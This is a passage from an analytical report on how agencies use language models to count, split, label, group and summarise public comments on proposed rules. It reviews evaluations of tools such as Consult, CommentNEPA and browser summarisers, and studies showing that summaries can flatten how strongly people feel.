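The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question from the form on 4 September 2026. On 10 September it rewrote the label to explain that the count includes unpublished submissions, but it did not correct the old totals. Marcum and Haddad dated both changes by comparing archived copies of the site's code. In their random sample of 300 proposed rules, the numbers of comments received and posted were usually close, but one maintenance order for a single Airbus Canada aircraft model showed 656,575 comments received and four posted. They can't prove that someone inflated the count, though they could think of no other explanation.

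Counting only posted comments can leave out most of the people who wrote, because agencies withhold some comments and post only a sample to represent others. The EPA received 121,798 comments on its 2026 proposal about which waters federal law protects and posted 2,095, including 47 samples from mass campaigns.

The fix may also have a drawback. With the question gone, a petition with 40,000 signatures in one file presumably counts as one submission. A reply under Haddad and Marcum's July post, which links to Devin Judge-Lord's research, describes an audit of attachments from 2005 to 2020 that claimed to represent more than 99 comments. The audit found inflated numbers only from organisations that were not legitimate. The reply argues that honest groups will now tell their members to write separately, which makes commenting harder and leaves officials with many more copies to handle. It also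 argues that the site should let verified organisations upload comments in bulk.

None of these counts measures intensity, but errors in them can give a summary the wrong proportions, a problem described in the first section. A language model that uses the site's old total for the grants rule will overstate the number of comments threefold, even if it reads them carefully.

### Splitting a letter into separate points

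A letter often makes several points that different specialists have to answer, so staff divide it into passages. Parker and colleagues call this bracketing. In their procedure, staff mark each passage as a comment or a non-comment, number each comment so it can be traced to the original letter, and assign it to a subject. A comment is usually one or more consecutive sentences expressing a distinct idea that an expert should examine. A non-comment contains neither context nor a specific request.

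A shopkeeper might send an agency this comment: "I have run this shop for nineteen years. I have hardly slept since I read your proposal. The new licence fee is more than I earned last winter, so I would have to close by the spring. If there must be a fee, please exempt shops with fewer than five staff."

The agency probably classifies the sentence about sleep as a non-comment. It sends the one about the fee to an economist and the request for an exemption to whoever is drafting exemptions. That person sees a courteous suggestion that could have come from anyone. They could use the number on the passage to find the original letter, but a busy official has no particular reason to do so.

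How much of the writer's voice survives this step depends on what the software returns. Parker and colleagues told the models to return exact quotations under subject headings. In one successful result, a passage filed under waste management kept the writer's judgment that neglecting the problem "is not near insanity; it is insanity". Six models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, closely matched how people had divided another short letter, but they missed points outside the scope of the review.

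The team also trained a model to label single sentences. In one test, it correctly labelled 91% of the sentences that belonged to comments but only 17% of those that did not. Wrongly keeping sentences leaves an agency with more to read, but it is the better mistake for someone who wants to know how strongly people feel, because the sentence about sleep would probably stay in.

These early methods divided letters inconsistently, according to slides from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), so its researchers built CommentNEPA to do the work in smaller steps. The tool summarises each letter, then extracts each concern with supporting quotations. *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (2025) tested it in four case studies and acknowledges that the extracted concerns are paraphrases that replace the writer's own words. Officials may think that the software has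 only sorted the comments when it has already begun to summarise them.

The quotations could make up for this if they included the strongest passages. The researchers scored them by checking whether the tool chose the same sentences as a subject expert. If the expert left out the sleepless nights, a tool that included them would score lower. A developer who used this score to improve the tool would be training it to leave out what the expert left out. The Northern Alaska Environmental Center's *AI is entering federal permitting* objects more broadly that comments are "not just data points to be processed", though it accepts that the tool may save agencies time.

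The Head Start system attached more information to each segment, with the model recording its topic, sentiment and intent, such as whether it was a question or a suggestion. A sentiment label comes closer to intensity than a topic label does, but it describes tone. A model could label the shopkeeper's sentence about the fee neutral because it is calm, even though it is the sentence that shows what she would lose.

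### Grouping similar points

After splitting submissions, an agency may have tens of thousands of passages, which it reduces to a manageable list of arguments. Staff can write the categories in advance or let software find groups in the comments. Experts on environmental reviews often write them in advance for familiar projects, such as renewing a nuclear plant's licence. *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* describes their "binning guidance", which lists the concerns they expect and gives examples for each category. Comments that are off topic or lack substance go into separate bins and receive more general responses.

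The CDC uses the other approach. HHS's *Use of Natural Language Processing for Topic Modeling* describes the agency's software, which clusters similar comments so that staff can review them by theme. Such software usually turns each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and groups comments whose numbers are close together. HHS adds that staff read all the comments afterwards, so the clusters determine the order of reading but don't replace it.

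Both methods group passages mainly by topic. "This fee would close my shop" and "this fee would be a nuisance" both concern costs to small businesses. A model can put both in the right category, and a tool can count them correctly, without recording that the fee would put one writer out of business and only inconvenience the other. The next section covers how often models choose the right category.

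HUD's lawyers could lose more of the difference when they combined groups. Suppose the software first finds 40 people who expect to close their businesses and 300 who dislike the paperwork. A lawyer merges them under "burdens on small businesses", and the software writes a new summary for all 340. People who expect to close are now 12% of the group, and a sentence about the typical member will be about paperwork. The closures are easier to keep if the software works from the two earlier summaries, since one mentions them, than if it returns to the comments and has to pick them out again from many more complaints about paperwork.

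Lawyers have good reason to merge groups, since one paragraph in the final rule may answer several related objections. Merging works less well when the objections call for different remedies. A simpler form would satisfy the 300 people but wouldn't save any of the 40 shops.

Agencies merged comments in this way long before language models. *Increasing Efficiency in Rule Making with Natural Language Processing*, an account of an earlier HHS test of sorting software, describes contractors and agency staff who sometimes sorted the same comments twice to check for completeness and accuracy. Their categories didn't record strength of feeling either. But a person who sorts letters by hand has to read them, and can tell a colleague that, for example, the ones from shopkeepers were desperate. Officials who receive finished groups from software lack this source of information about how strongly commenters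 felt.

### Choosing which arguments to answer

The last step before drafting shortens the list again. On HUD's slides, DOGE told staff to select the arguments "you believe should be in the Final Rule". If nobody selects an argument, the draft leaves it out and doesn't reflect the people who made it. Staff would also have had a direction to follow, because the instructions for the earlier review of regulations made elimination "the default case". In another version of the slides, the software has a larger role, and the model groups the comments and writes responses before staff review both.

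The agency must still answer significant comments. The federal appeals court in Washington has warned that an agency that relies on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach its duty to consider them, as an essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation notes.

DOGE estimated that lawyers spend ten hours per section of regulation analysing and answering more than 100,000 comments, and that its software would reduce this to 12 minutes. In that time a lawyer could read about 3,000 words, or thirty 100-word comments. FedScoop reports that the time for comment analysis would fall from 36 hours to 2.4, but those figures match the 93% reduction that DOGE claimed for the whole process, so they probably cover every step. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that even the original estimate was "wildly incorrect", because reviewing comments often took weeks on rules that the department was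 trying to finish quickly.

The EPA may use AI to identify substantive comments, separate their arguments and sort them by theme, and it tells the public that staff base their responses on the comments themselves. Chemnick (2025), in *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal*, reported this policy while the agency was preparing to repeal its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. The EPA also warns that a comment that only expresses support or disagreement gives it "general feedback". If the software applies the same standard, it could discard plain statements of strong opposition before it groups any arguments.

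An agency can't easily tell whether its list of arguments is complete. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, argues that agencies should not use a model where checking its work takes as much effort as doing the work, and that comment review may be such a case. Staff might have to read the whole docket to be sure that the model has missed nothing. He suggests running the model on comments from past rulemakings and comparing the results with the agency's own analysis, or checking its summaries against a sample of comments that staff already consider significant.

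Both tests could reveal a missing argument with much less work than reading every comment. They would be worse at revealing lost intensity, because an agency's past analyses mostly record the arguments it had to answer. A model could reproduce one of those analyses perfectly and still leave out how much the outcome mattered to commenters.

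## How models sort comments by position and theme

To report how many people support a rule and why, an agency needs the same few facts about every comment. A language model can collect these facts by labelling each comment. Software gives the model the proposed rule, a list of fields and a batch of comments, and the model fills in the fields for each one. The usual fields are the writer's stance, their main argument and what kind of person or organisation they are. Staff can then count the labels and draw charts without going back to the comments.

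### What the labels record

Researchers define each label in a codebook, as they would for human assistants. In *AI as a Research Assistant for Regulatory Studies*, Thevenard (2026) describes doing this for 5,814 comments sent to ANATEL, Brazil's telecommunications regulator. The records listed 4,795 of the writers as "individuals", many of them only because nobody had noted whom they represented. Thevenard told the model to look for explicit evidence of an affiliation, quote it, and leave the label unchanged if it found none. After he checked the quotations, 1,741 comments moved to a more informative category. Quotations make labels easy to check because a person can read one sentence instead of the whole comment.

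He also had the model record what commenters wanted on five aspects of regulation, such as deadlines and reporting. It entered +1 for stricter rules, −1 for looser ones, and 0 if the comment was unclear or didn't mention the subject. These numbers show only direction, unlike the similar-looking scores given to the hundred commenters in the first section. A company that wants two more weeks to comply and one that wants ten more years both get −1 for deadlines.

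### Four models and one food-assistance rule

Najera and colleagues examined how much labels depend on the model that assigns them. They used 1,260 comments on a 2016 proposal about what shops must stock if they accept federal food-assistance benefits. They first let each of four models describe a comment's main argument in a word or two of its own. They tried five wordings of the instructions, including a minimal version, one full of synonyms and one that told the model to act as a senior policy analyst.

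They then gave the models 17 categories that nutrition researchers had drawn up in an earlier study of the same docket, and ran each model ten times. They labelled 150 comments themselves to score the results.

| Model | Stance accuracy, free labels | Stance accuracy, expert list | Theme accuracy, expert list | Themes invented, free labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.5% | 93% | 70% | 232 |
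| GPT-5.4 | 92.7% | 93% | 63% | 237 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.3% | 91% | 55% | 162 |
| Mistral Medium | 95.6% | 92% | 41% | 137 |

All four models were good at telling support from opposition, and the wording of the instructions made little difference. Sorting comments by theme was much harder. Mistral had the best stance accuracy with free labels but the worst theme accuracy, so an agency that chose a model by that stance result would have picked the least accurate one for themes.

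The models also disagreed with one another. When they wrote their own theme labels, all four gave the same theme to 18 comments (1.4%), and 78.3% of comments received three or four different themes. When they chose from the expert list, all four agreed on 29.9% of comments, and the share with three or four different themes fell to 12.4%. Najera and colleagues conclude that the list suppresses disagreement without resolving it.

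Disagreement about stance rose slightly with the list, from 6.3% of comments to 8.7%. The list's design may explain this. Seven of its categories belong to supporters and ten to opponents, and the model takes the stance from the category it picks. Worry about food spoiling, for example, appears only among the opposing arguments. If a supporter's main point is that fresh produce will spoil, the model must either record her as an opponent or file her comment under a point she cared about less.

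### How much of the disagreement is wording

The 1.4% figure makes the models look further apart than they were, because a small difference in phrasing between labels of one or two words can look like a different theme. In one of the study's examples of deep disagreement, all four models recorded that the commenter opposed the rule, and their labels included "Reduced Access", "Access Loss", "Access Concerns" and "Food Access". Most readers would say the models had understood the comment in much the same way.

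Wording also affects the comparison between models and instructions. The researchers scored the overlap between two runs' themes the way software compares near-duplicate letters, so identical lists score 1. Runs of the same model with different instructions scored 0.13 on average, and runs of different models scored 0.03. The choice of model seems to matter more than the instructions, but the measure counts only identical labels as matches. Najera and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap may only show that each model tends to use certain words.

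The results from the expert list are better evidence because every model had the same options, but several categories overlap. For example, "Nutrition", "Health" and the relationship between the two are separate categories, and a model was marked wrong if it chose a category similar to the researchers' choice. Mistral's theme accuracy was 41%, but it may have understood some of the comments it labelled differently from the researchers. Even so, an official who counted Mistral's labels could rank the arguments differently from one who counted Gemini's.

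One technical docket is also a narrow basis for general conclusions, because the models might agree more often on comments with simpler or more polarised arguments. Of the 1,260 comments, 475 were near-copies of nine campaign templates. The agreement figures include every copy, so a disagreement about one popular template could count a hundred times.

### One comment, several fair readings

Some of the disagreement comes from the comments themselves. A convenience store worker wrote to oppose the rule, explaining that the store was already stocking more fresh food but had other customers and also sold hot meals and non-food items. The worker said that having to display a set number of units at all times would make perishable food go to waste.

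GPT labelled this "small store burden", Gemini "Inventory waste", and Llama and Mistral both "small business impact". The study's human annotator wrote "Rules will restrict convenience stores' ability to operate". All of these labels are fair, but they could lead an agency to different remedies. An official who reads about waste might lower the minimum stock of perishable goods, while one who reads about a burden on small stores might exempt them altogether.

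The labels also differ in strength. "Small business impact" could describe either a minor inconvenience or a bankruptcy. After seeing the models' labels, the annotator changed the description to "Unworkable requirements for convenience stores", which is closer to an outright objection.

### Using disagreement to decide what people read

Najera and colleagues propose an Interpretive Audit Pipeline, which uses such differences to direct human attention. An agency has several models label every comment and takes each model's most frequent label. It then sorts the comments into four groups: those on which all the models agree, those with two themes, those with three or four, and those on which the models disagree about stance. Staff read the comments on which the models disagree. The agency records which model produced each label instead of merging the labels into one answer.

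The researchers tried part of this on 40 comments, ten from each group, half typed into the web form and half attached as documents. Four models and one human annotator labelled the comments independently. The researchers then showed each model the other models' labels and showed the annotator the labels from all four. GPT and Gemini each changed nine labels, Mistral and Llama each changed 17, and the annotator changed 21. Twelve of the annotator's changes moved towards a model's first-round reading, and nine produced a reading that had not appeared in the first round.

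Those nine are the best sign that the procedure helps people think about a comment instead of copying the software. But the annotator had been told to reread every comment, and rereading alone might have prompted some of the changes. The study had no comparison group to separate the two effects. Nobody judged whether the revised labels were better, and the number of new readings depends on how similar two labels must be to count as the same.

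The amount of reading depends on an agency's criteria for human review. With the expert list, the models disagreed in some way about 883 of the 1,260 comments. Reviewing only comments with three or four themes and those where the models disagreed about stance would leave 266 to read.

The audit can also miss strong feeling, because the models disagree about comments that are hard to classify, and a desperate comment can be easy to classify. If a shopkeeper begs the agency to drop a rule because its costs will ruin her, all four models will probably choose "oppose" and a label about cost. Because they agree, nobody has a particular reason to read her letter.

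### The missing field for strength

Two invented comments on the food-assistance rule show what happens when the record has no field for how much the writer cares. Their labels are the ones the expert list and its instructions would probably produce.

| Field | "I'd rather keep the current rule. The extra stock might cost us a little." | "Please don't do this. The extra stock will finish my shop, and it's all I have." |
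|---|---|---|
| Stance | Oppose | Oppose |
| Main argument | Cost-benefit argument | Cost-benefit argument |
| Submitter type | Retail/Business | Retail/Business |
| Confidence | High | High |

Both records are correct, and they are identical, so greater accuracy on these fields would not help.

The "confidence" rating concerns the labelling, not the commenter's conviction. Most of the free-label instructions define it as how clearly the text supports the labels, and the instructions for the expert list define it as how well the comment fits the chosen category. One commenter strongly supported the rule and called better access to fresh food "monumentally important". The models all chose labels about access to healthy food. A high confidence rating would mean that the comment was clear, and a hypothetical comment that said "I mildly support this rule" would be just as clear.

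When a comment makes several points, the model must choose the primary or most emphasised one under the expert-list version of the instructions. This is the closest the instructions come to addressing intensity, but although the model has to judge emphasis, it records only the category. Under the free-label version, the model also writes a sentence explaining the argument, which could preserve words such as "finish my shop". Najera and colleagues did not test whether those sentences kept the strength of the original.

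People can mistake a model's certainty about a comment's position for the strength of the commenter's feeling, as happened in an analysis of comments on a housing rule. In 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed to repeal its rules on policies that disproportionately harm protected groups, even unintentionally. Mugge-Durum, Lam and Akinwumi (2026), in *At-Risk Communities & the Proposed HUD Rule*, used four models to sort 592 comments for the National Fair Housing Alliance, which opposed the repeal. The models estimated the probability that each comment belonged to each of five classes. The paper treats a high average probability for the opposing class as a sign that comments are "strongly arguing against" the change.

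The average probability of opposition can't show how strongly commenters feel. Suppose a model gives 90 of 100 comments a 0.95 probability of opposing new rules, and gives the other ten 0.05. The average is 0.86, whether the 90 commenters are furious or only slightly prefer the old rules. It is high because most of the comments are opposed and their stance is easy to recognise.

Mugge-Durum and colleagues also report a sharp division, with very few commenters in the middle. Their classes included moderate support but not moderate opposition, so a commenter with mild objections could easily be grouped with the fiercest opponents. The New Zealand ministry's four categories had the same gap.

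### How Consult labels responses

The British government's Consult tool records more of what people argue, and its makers' evaluations also report good accuracy. DSIT, the British technology department, describes the steps in a public record of the tool. A model first classifies each response by whether it agrees with the proposal. It then suggests themes from batches of responses and merges the ones that overlap. After officials review the list, the model assigns each response as many themes as apply. The shopkeeper who wrote about a licence fee could be counted under both its cost and her request for an exemption.

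Before the final step, the model neutralises themes whose wording implies agreement or disagreement. If people call a fee "ruinous", for example, the theme might become "level of the licence fee". This is sensible for counting, because supporters and opponents may both discuss the fee and their stance is already recorded. But the neutral theme no longer shows that anyone expected the fee to ruin them. The documentation for Incubator for AI's *ThemeFinder*, the software package behind Consult, mentions emotional tone in the first step, but according to DSIT's record, that step only labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing.

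### What reviewers found

Most evaluations of Consult report an F1 score, which measures how closely two sets of labels match. For a single response, the score is twice the number of shared themes divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. If a reviewer ticks A and C and Consult ticks only A, the score is 2 × 1 / (2 + 1), or 0.67. Identical sets score 1. Evaluators average the scores over all responses.

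In the first comparison, in November 2024, two policy advisers each labelled 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior colleague decided the correct labels. Consult matched the senior colleague's label for stance about 85% of the time, about as often as the advisers did. It matched the senior colleague's themes exactly 62% of the time, compared with 70–73% for the advisers. The two advisers matched each other's themes 62% of the time.

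In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) then tested the tool on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six reviewers divided the responses among themselves and corrected Consult's themes where needed. They left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses, and the average F1 score was 0.76.

In the largest test, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to the Department for Work and Pensions' proposals to reform disability benefits (Incubator for AI, *Consult Evaluation*, 2025). Agreement between Consult and a single reviewer scored 0.816, compared with 0.710 between pairs of reviewers. The tool performed about equally well for people with and without disabilities.

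In the comparison where Consult's labels look more reliable than people's, each reviewer started with Consult's ticks and changed the ones they disagreed with. If two reviewers each changed one response in five, independently and in different ways, Consult would match each of them on 80% of responses, but they would match each other on only 64%, because each would have made changes that the other had not. Consult would score higher even if every change were a correction. The two scores also come from different phases of the test, and policy staff gave feedback on the themes in between.

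The Department for Transport has a similar tool, and its results suggest how much seeing the labels first might matter. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.75 when people labelled the responses without seeing the tool's answers, and 0.93 when they amended the tool's labels. The two tests used different consultations, so the whole gap can't be attributed to reviewers accepting the tool's labels. Still, 0.75 is the better guide to how closely the tool matches people who work independently.

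A third test of Consult used responses to the Independent Water Commission, a review of the water industry in England and Wales. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. These percentages favour Consult because it could match either group. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

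Agreement was much lower for one set of responses about disability benefits, which people had sent through a campaign website. One of the three questions asked how losing Personal Independence Payment would affect their lives. In the first phase, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, its score rose to 0.86. Changes to the themes may explain some of the improvement, but the second phase also used new reviewers and responses, and the evaluation doesn't separate these effects. The low early scores may mean that even people find it difficult to fit personal accounts of hardship into a list of themes.

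### What that accuracy covers

Together, these evaluations are reasonable evidence that Consult usually finds the themes a person would find. It more often misses a theme than adds a wrong one. Reviewers of the disability benefits responses, for example, added 19,047 theme labels and removed 6,498.

The evaluators cared more about the order of the themes than about exact counts, and the order was mostly stable. But on one question in the Scottish consultation, Consult counted 318 responses for the leading theme, while reviewers counted 250 and moved it to second place. In the disability benefits test, the comparison of rankings left out themes found in fewer than 5% of responses, so it provides little evidence of how well Consult counts rare arguments.

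None of the published scores measures strength of feeling. The Scottish reviewers used the label "Other" 793 times, while Consult used it 47 times. One reason they gave was that they needed somewhere to put responses with negative sentiment. In about a third of the cases where they added "Other", they removed "No reason given", and some of those responses may have expressed a strong objection without an argument. Makinson and colleagues do not count the use of "Other" for negative sentiment as an error by Consult, which is fair, since nobody had asked the tool to record it.

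Officials may also read fewer responses themselves. In May 2025 the UK government announced that officials would soon use Consult on major consultations without reviewing every response, although they would still check the themes and how the tool had sorted responses into them. For the water review, experts spent 22 hours checking the results from more than 50,000 responses. That is less than two seconds per response, so they presumably checked a sample.

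The Independent Water Commission (2025) published the results in a summary that also quotes some comments directly. Staff read long submissions from organisations separately. One question asked what people most wanted from the water system, and 361 people who chose "other" explained their answer. The summary lists their top five themes, beginning with nationalisation, which was "mentioned in 19% of responses", or by about 69 people. Someone who mentioned nationalisation in passing counts as much towards that figure as someone who wrote about nothing else.

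## How summarising changes tone and strength

After software sorts the comments by side and subject, a language model summarises each group in a sentence or two. The summary can make a view sound milder than the people who hold it would. Najera and colleagues cite research showing that US agencies adjust proposed rules in response to the tone of comments as well as their substance, so a change in tone could affect a decision.

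### Merging and shortening

Suppose three people comment on a licence fee. One would have to close her shop, another would have to dismiss his only employee, and the third finds the fee annoying. A model summarising them in one sentence might write, "Some commenters raised concerns about cost." The sentence is weak because it has to be true of all three. If their objections have strengths of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average is 0.6, but a claim that fits everyone can be no stronger than 0.2. That limit would be the same if 99 of 100 commenters faced closure and the other was merely annoyed.

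The model could avoid this by giving a range, or by counting the people who expect to lose a business or a job, but either takes more words. This part of the explanation follows from logic alone, but it would take data to find out how often models write the vague sentence.

Shortening a single comment can also weaken it, because details like "deeply" and "nineteen years" are easy to cut without making the sentence ungrammatical or false. Qualifiers like "perhaps" and "only if" are also easy to cut, and the view sounds firmer without them. A model that reduces "I support this only if small shops are exempt" to "supports the rule" makes the commenter seem more enthusiastic than she was.

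A single edit can make a judgment firmer in one way and qualify it in another. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who had written that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". The researchers asked a Claude model to correct only the grammar. The model removed "perhaps", which made the judgment firmer, but added that the country would not be ready until it could use the cars efficiently, which made the judgment temporary.

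There is therefore no reason to expect shortening alone to make summaries consistently milder. If summaries are milder than the original comments much more often than they are stronger, something else is probably contributing, such as how developers train the models.

### Anger and fear in news summaries

The largest study of the direction of change, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), used 13,777 political news articles from 15 US outlets, five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning. In February and March 2026, the web browsers Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet each summarised every article with their built-in AI features, producing 41,331 summaries.

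The researchers then had GPT-5.2 rate each article and summary for anger and for fear on a scale of 0 (none), 1 (moderate) and 2 (strong). Anger meant expressions of frustration, irritation or rage, and fear meant anxiety, apprehension or dread. A summary counted as toned down if its rating was lower than the article's, even by one point.

On average across the browsers, the summaries reduced anger for 56.1% of the angry articles and introduced it for 2.3% of the others. They reduced fear for 21.2% of the articles that expressed it and introduced it for 11.7% of those that did not.

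These percentages have different denominators, so subtracting one from the other is misleading. Of the 13,777 articles, 10,693 expressed some fear and 3,084 expressed none. For an average browser, about 2,270 summaries expressed less fear than the original article, and about 360 added fear where the article had none. Reductions were therefore over six times as common as introductions, although the reduction rate was less than twice the introduction rate. For anger, the counts are roughly 4,600 and 130. Neither rate includes cases where a moderately angry article has a strongly angry summary.

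The ratings show what happened at the top of the scale:

| Rating | Articles | Edge summaries | Chrome summaries | Comet summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong anger | 791 | 37 | 118 | 249 |
| Moderate anger | 7,407 | 2,751 | 4,464 | 5,343 |
| No anger | 5,579 | 10,989 | 9,195 | 8,185 |
| Strong fear | 1,887 | 963 | 1,296 | 1,520 |
| Moderate fear | 8,806 | 8,038 | 8,595 | 8,449 |
| No fear | 3,084 | 4,776 | 3,886 | 3,808 |

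Strong anger almost disappeared from Edge's summaries, and even Comet's included less than a third as many strongly angry texts as the original articles. Edge toned down 73% of the angry articles, Chrome 53% and Comet 42%. All three summarised the same articles, so the amount of anger lost depends partly on the product, whether because of its model, instructions or summary length. Edge usually began by describing its output as a "clear, concise summary", but in 3.5% of cases it used the word "neutral" instead.

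Edge removed the most anger, but it was also the most accurate browser, so an editor who checked only facts would have preferred it. The articles supported 88.3% of the sentences in Edge's summaries, compared with 83.4% for Comet and 76.6% for Chrome.

The pattern was different for fear. Xia and colleagues read 70 articles that expressed no fear but whose summaries all did. This was usually because the summaries stated a criticism or threat more directly and with fewer hedges. One article took 20 paragraphs, with quotations from both sides, to explain why Americans were unlikely to receive promised "DOGE dividend" payments. Its summaries opened by saying that the payments would almost certainly not happen. Another article began with firefighters bringing a fire under control, but its summaries began with the fire breaking out.

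Anger may fall more than fear because anger often depends on the writer's choice of words, which a paraphrase replaces, while a war is frightening even when described plainly. The study did not test this or any other explanation. On immigration, the Middle East and crime, the browsers introduced fear at slightly higher rates than they reduced it, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

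A separate classifier rated how personal each text was, meaning how much it relied on opinions, anecdotes and individual experiences. Of the articles with a personal tone, 72.7% received less personal summaries, while 1.7% of articles received more personal ones. For public comments, losing this personal content could matter more than losing anger, because personal stakes are often better evidence of intensity than tone.

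The anger and fear ratings are imprecise. When the researchers compared them with one person's ratings of 25 articles and their 75 summaries, the two sets of ratings matched 80% of the time on anger and 74% on fear. That agreement is high enough to establish a change as large as the one in anger, but small differences in fear should be treated with more caution.

A news summary may be better if it is calmer than the original article. Xia and colleagues point out that partisan news can polarise readers and that negative news drives some of them away from politics. They also note that emotional language can convey how urgent or important an event is. A reader who wants to know what happened may prefer a summary without the reporter's anger, but an agency asks commenters for their views, and those include their attitude.

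Anger is also a poor guide to intensity. The polite shopkeeper from the first section would probably score 0 for anger, so summarising her comment could not lower her score. A summary could remove every angry word from a docket and still include the fact that 40 shops expect to close. The browser study is strong evidence that AI summaries change tone, but only indirect evidence about how well they convey what people stand to lose.

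### Product reviews, interviews and debates

Product reviews are closer to public comments, since each records how a person feels about something. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini then classified each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative.

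Three of the models kept the same category for 84% to 85.5% of the reviews. This is the nearest thing to a finding of no loss in a direct test on opinions. The fourth, Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini, kept it for only 65.5%. Adding up the researchers' figures for each kind of change shows which way the remaining summaries moved:

| Model | Reviews that became neutral | Neutral reviews that became positive or negative | Interviews that became neutral | Neutral interviews that became positive or negative |
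|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 11.3% | 3.1% | 13.1% | 11.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.5% | 2.9% | 11.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.9% | 2.4% | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | 28.1% | 2.4% | 15.5% | 9.9% |

Summaries of reviews shifted the tone to neutral at least three times as often as away from it. The most common shift was from positive to neutral, so the models played down praise more often than complaints. For interviews, shifts toward and away from neutral were nearly equal, because many neutral interviews received negative summaries. Flattening therefore seems to depend on the kind of text as well as the model.

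The percentages are shares of all the texts, unlike those in the browser study. GPT-3.5-turbo turned 7.4% of all reviews from positive to neutral. If 60% of the reviews had been positive, that would be about one positive review in eight.

Three categories also cannot show a change of degree. "This ruined my holiday" and "slightly disappointing" are both negative, so the test would record no change if a model replaced one with the other. Some of the recorded changes, however, may be classifier errors. The models tested are old and mostly small, so current ones may do better or worse.

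Summarising a parliamentary debate, like summarising a docket of public comments, means combining many people's views. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) examined how well summaries by two Claude models, Sonnet and the smaller Haiku, preserved the balance of argument in two European Parliament debates. The study scored support for each provision under debate from 0 to 1, starting at 0.5, and gave each argument a speaker made an initial weight of 0.2.

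In the simplest case, where the arguments address only the provision, not one another, *n* arguments on the same side have a combined weight of 1 − 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>. The provision's score is then 0.5 plus half the difference between the weight in favour and the weight against. With three arguments on each side, both weights are 0.488 and the score remains 0.5. If a summary keeps all three arguments in favour but only one against, the opposition looks weaker and the score rises to 0.5 + (0.488 − 0.2)/2, or about 0.64.

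Something similar happened to a provision asking the European Commission and national governments to continue the Better Regulation programme. It scored 0.47 in the debate, which is slight net opposition. Haiku's summary kept three supporting arguments and one opposing argument, and the score rose to 0.89. That score is higher than in the invented example because arguments can also strengthen or weaken one another. Sonnet's summary kept more of the criticism, and the provision scored 0.54.

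Across both debates, the summaries preserved the direction of the balance for only 19% to 53% of provisions. These figures make the summaries look worse than they are because the test is strict. Sonnet's small move from 0.47 to 0.54, for example, counts as a failure because it crosses the midpoint. Claude Haiku also identified the arguments and how they related to one another, and in a separate test it matched human judgments of such relations only 68% of the time. The score counts arguments and does not measure how strongly the speakers felt. Even so, Haiku's summary made a contested provision look almost settled, and both models' summaries of that debate scored 0.84 on a common measure of similarity in meaning.

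### Training towards neutral wording

Developers often train a summarising model in stages. The model first learns to imitate example summaries. People then compare pairs of summaries, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. Finally, the summariser learns to write summaries that the reward model scores highly. If emotional wording pleases some people and annoys others, plain wording may be a safer way to score well.

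In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) tested whether this training makes summaries more neutral. They trained two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on Reddit posts and news articles with clearly positive or negative sentiment. They then measured the variance of the summaries' sentiment scores, which would be zero if every summary were neutral.

The variance was 30% to 40% lower after training on preferences than after training on examples alone. A method that learns directly from the preferences, without a separate reward model, reduced it by 25% to 30%. Three people who compared 50 pairs of summaries also found the preference-trained ones more neutral. This is fairly good evidence that preference training can flatten summaries, at least in small models.

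The researchers' explanation of how it does so is less convincing. In the last stage of training, the model tries to maximise, on average,

*R* − β log(π / π<sub>ref</sub>)

Here *R* is the reward model's score for a summary. π is the probability that the model now gives that summary, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability it gave before this stage. The second term penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, and a larger β increases the penalty.

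The variance was 0.210 before this stage. Afterwards it was 0.184 with the penalty weight β at 0.05, 0.121 at 0.10 and 0.073 at 0.20. A heavier penalty should have the opposite effect, because it should hold the model closer to its starting point. Krasitskii and colleagues say the penalty suppresses emotional words, but they do not explain why a stronger pull towards the original model should produce summaries less like the original's.

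They also attribute about 82% of the suppression to the penalty, but their table suggests that 82% is instead the negative share of the penalty's own influence on emotional words. The reward model's influence was also mostly negative, at 58%. The experiment therefore supports the claim that preference training reduces emotional range but does not establish the mechanism.

The way people evaluate summaries might add to the pressure. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 3,000 opinions on ten public questions and had models summarise them. Another 4,500 people then wrote their own opinions and rated a summary on how well it represented their opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was for making policy. A neutral summary was one that avoided biased language and kept a balanced stance.

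A developer who chose models by their neutrality scores might end up with milder summaries, though the study did not test this. Neutral reporting does not require mild wording. "Forty shopkeepers wrote that the fee would ruin them" takes no side on the fee. But a rater who sees the word "ruin" may think the summary is biased, and none of the four scores directly measures whether it shows how strongly the shopkeepers felt.

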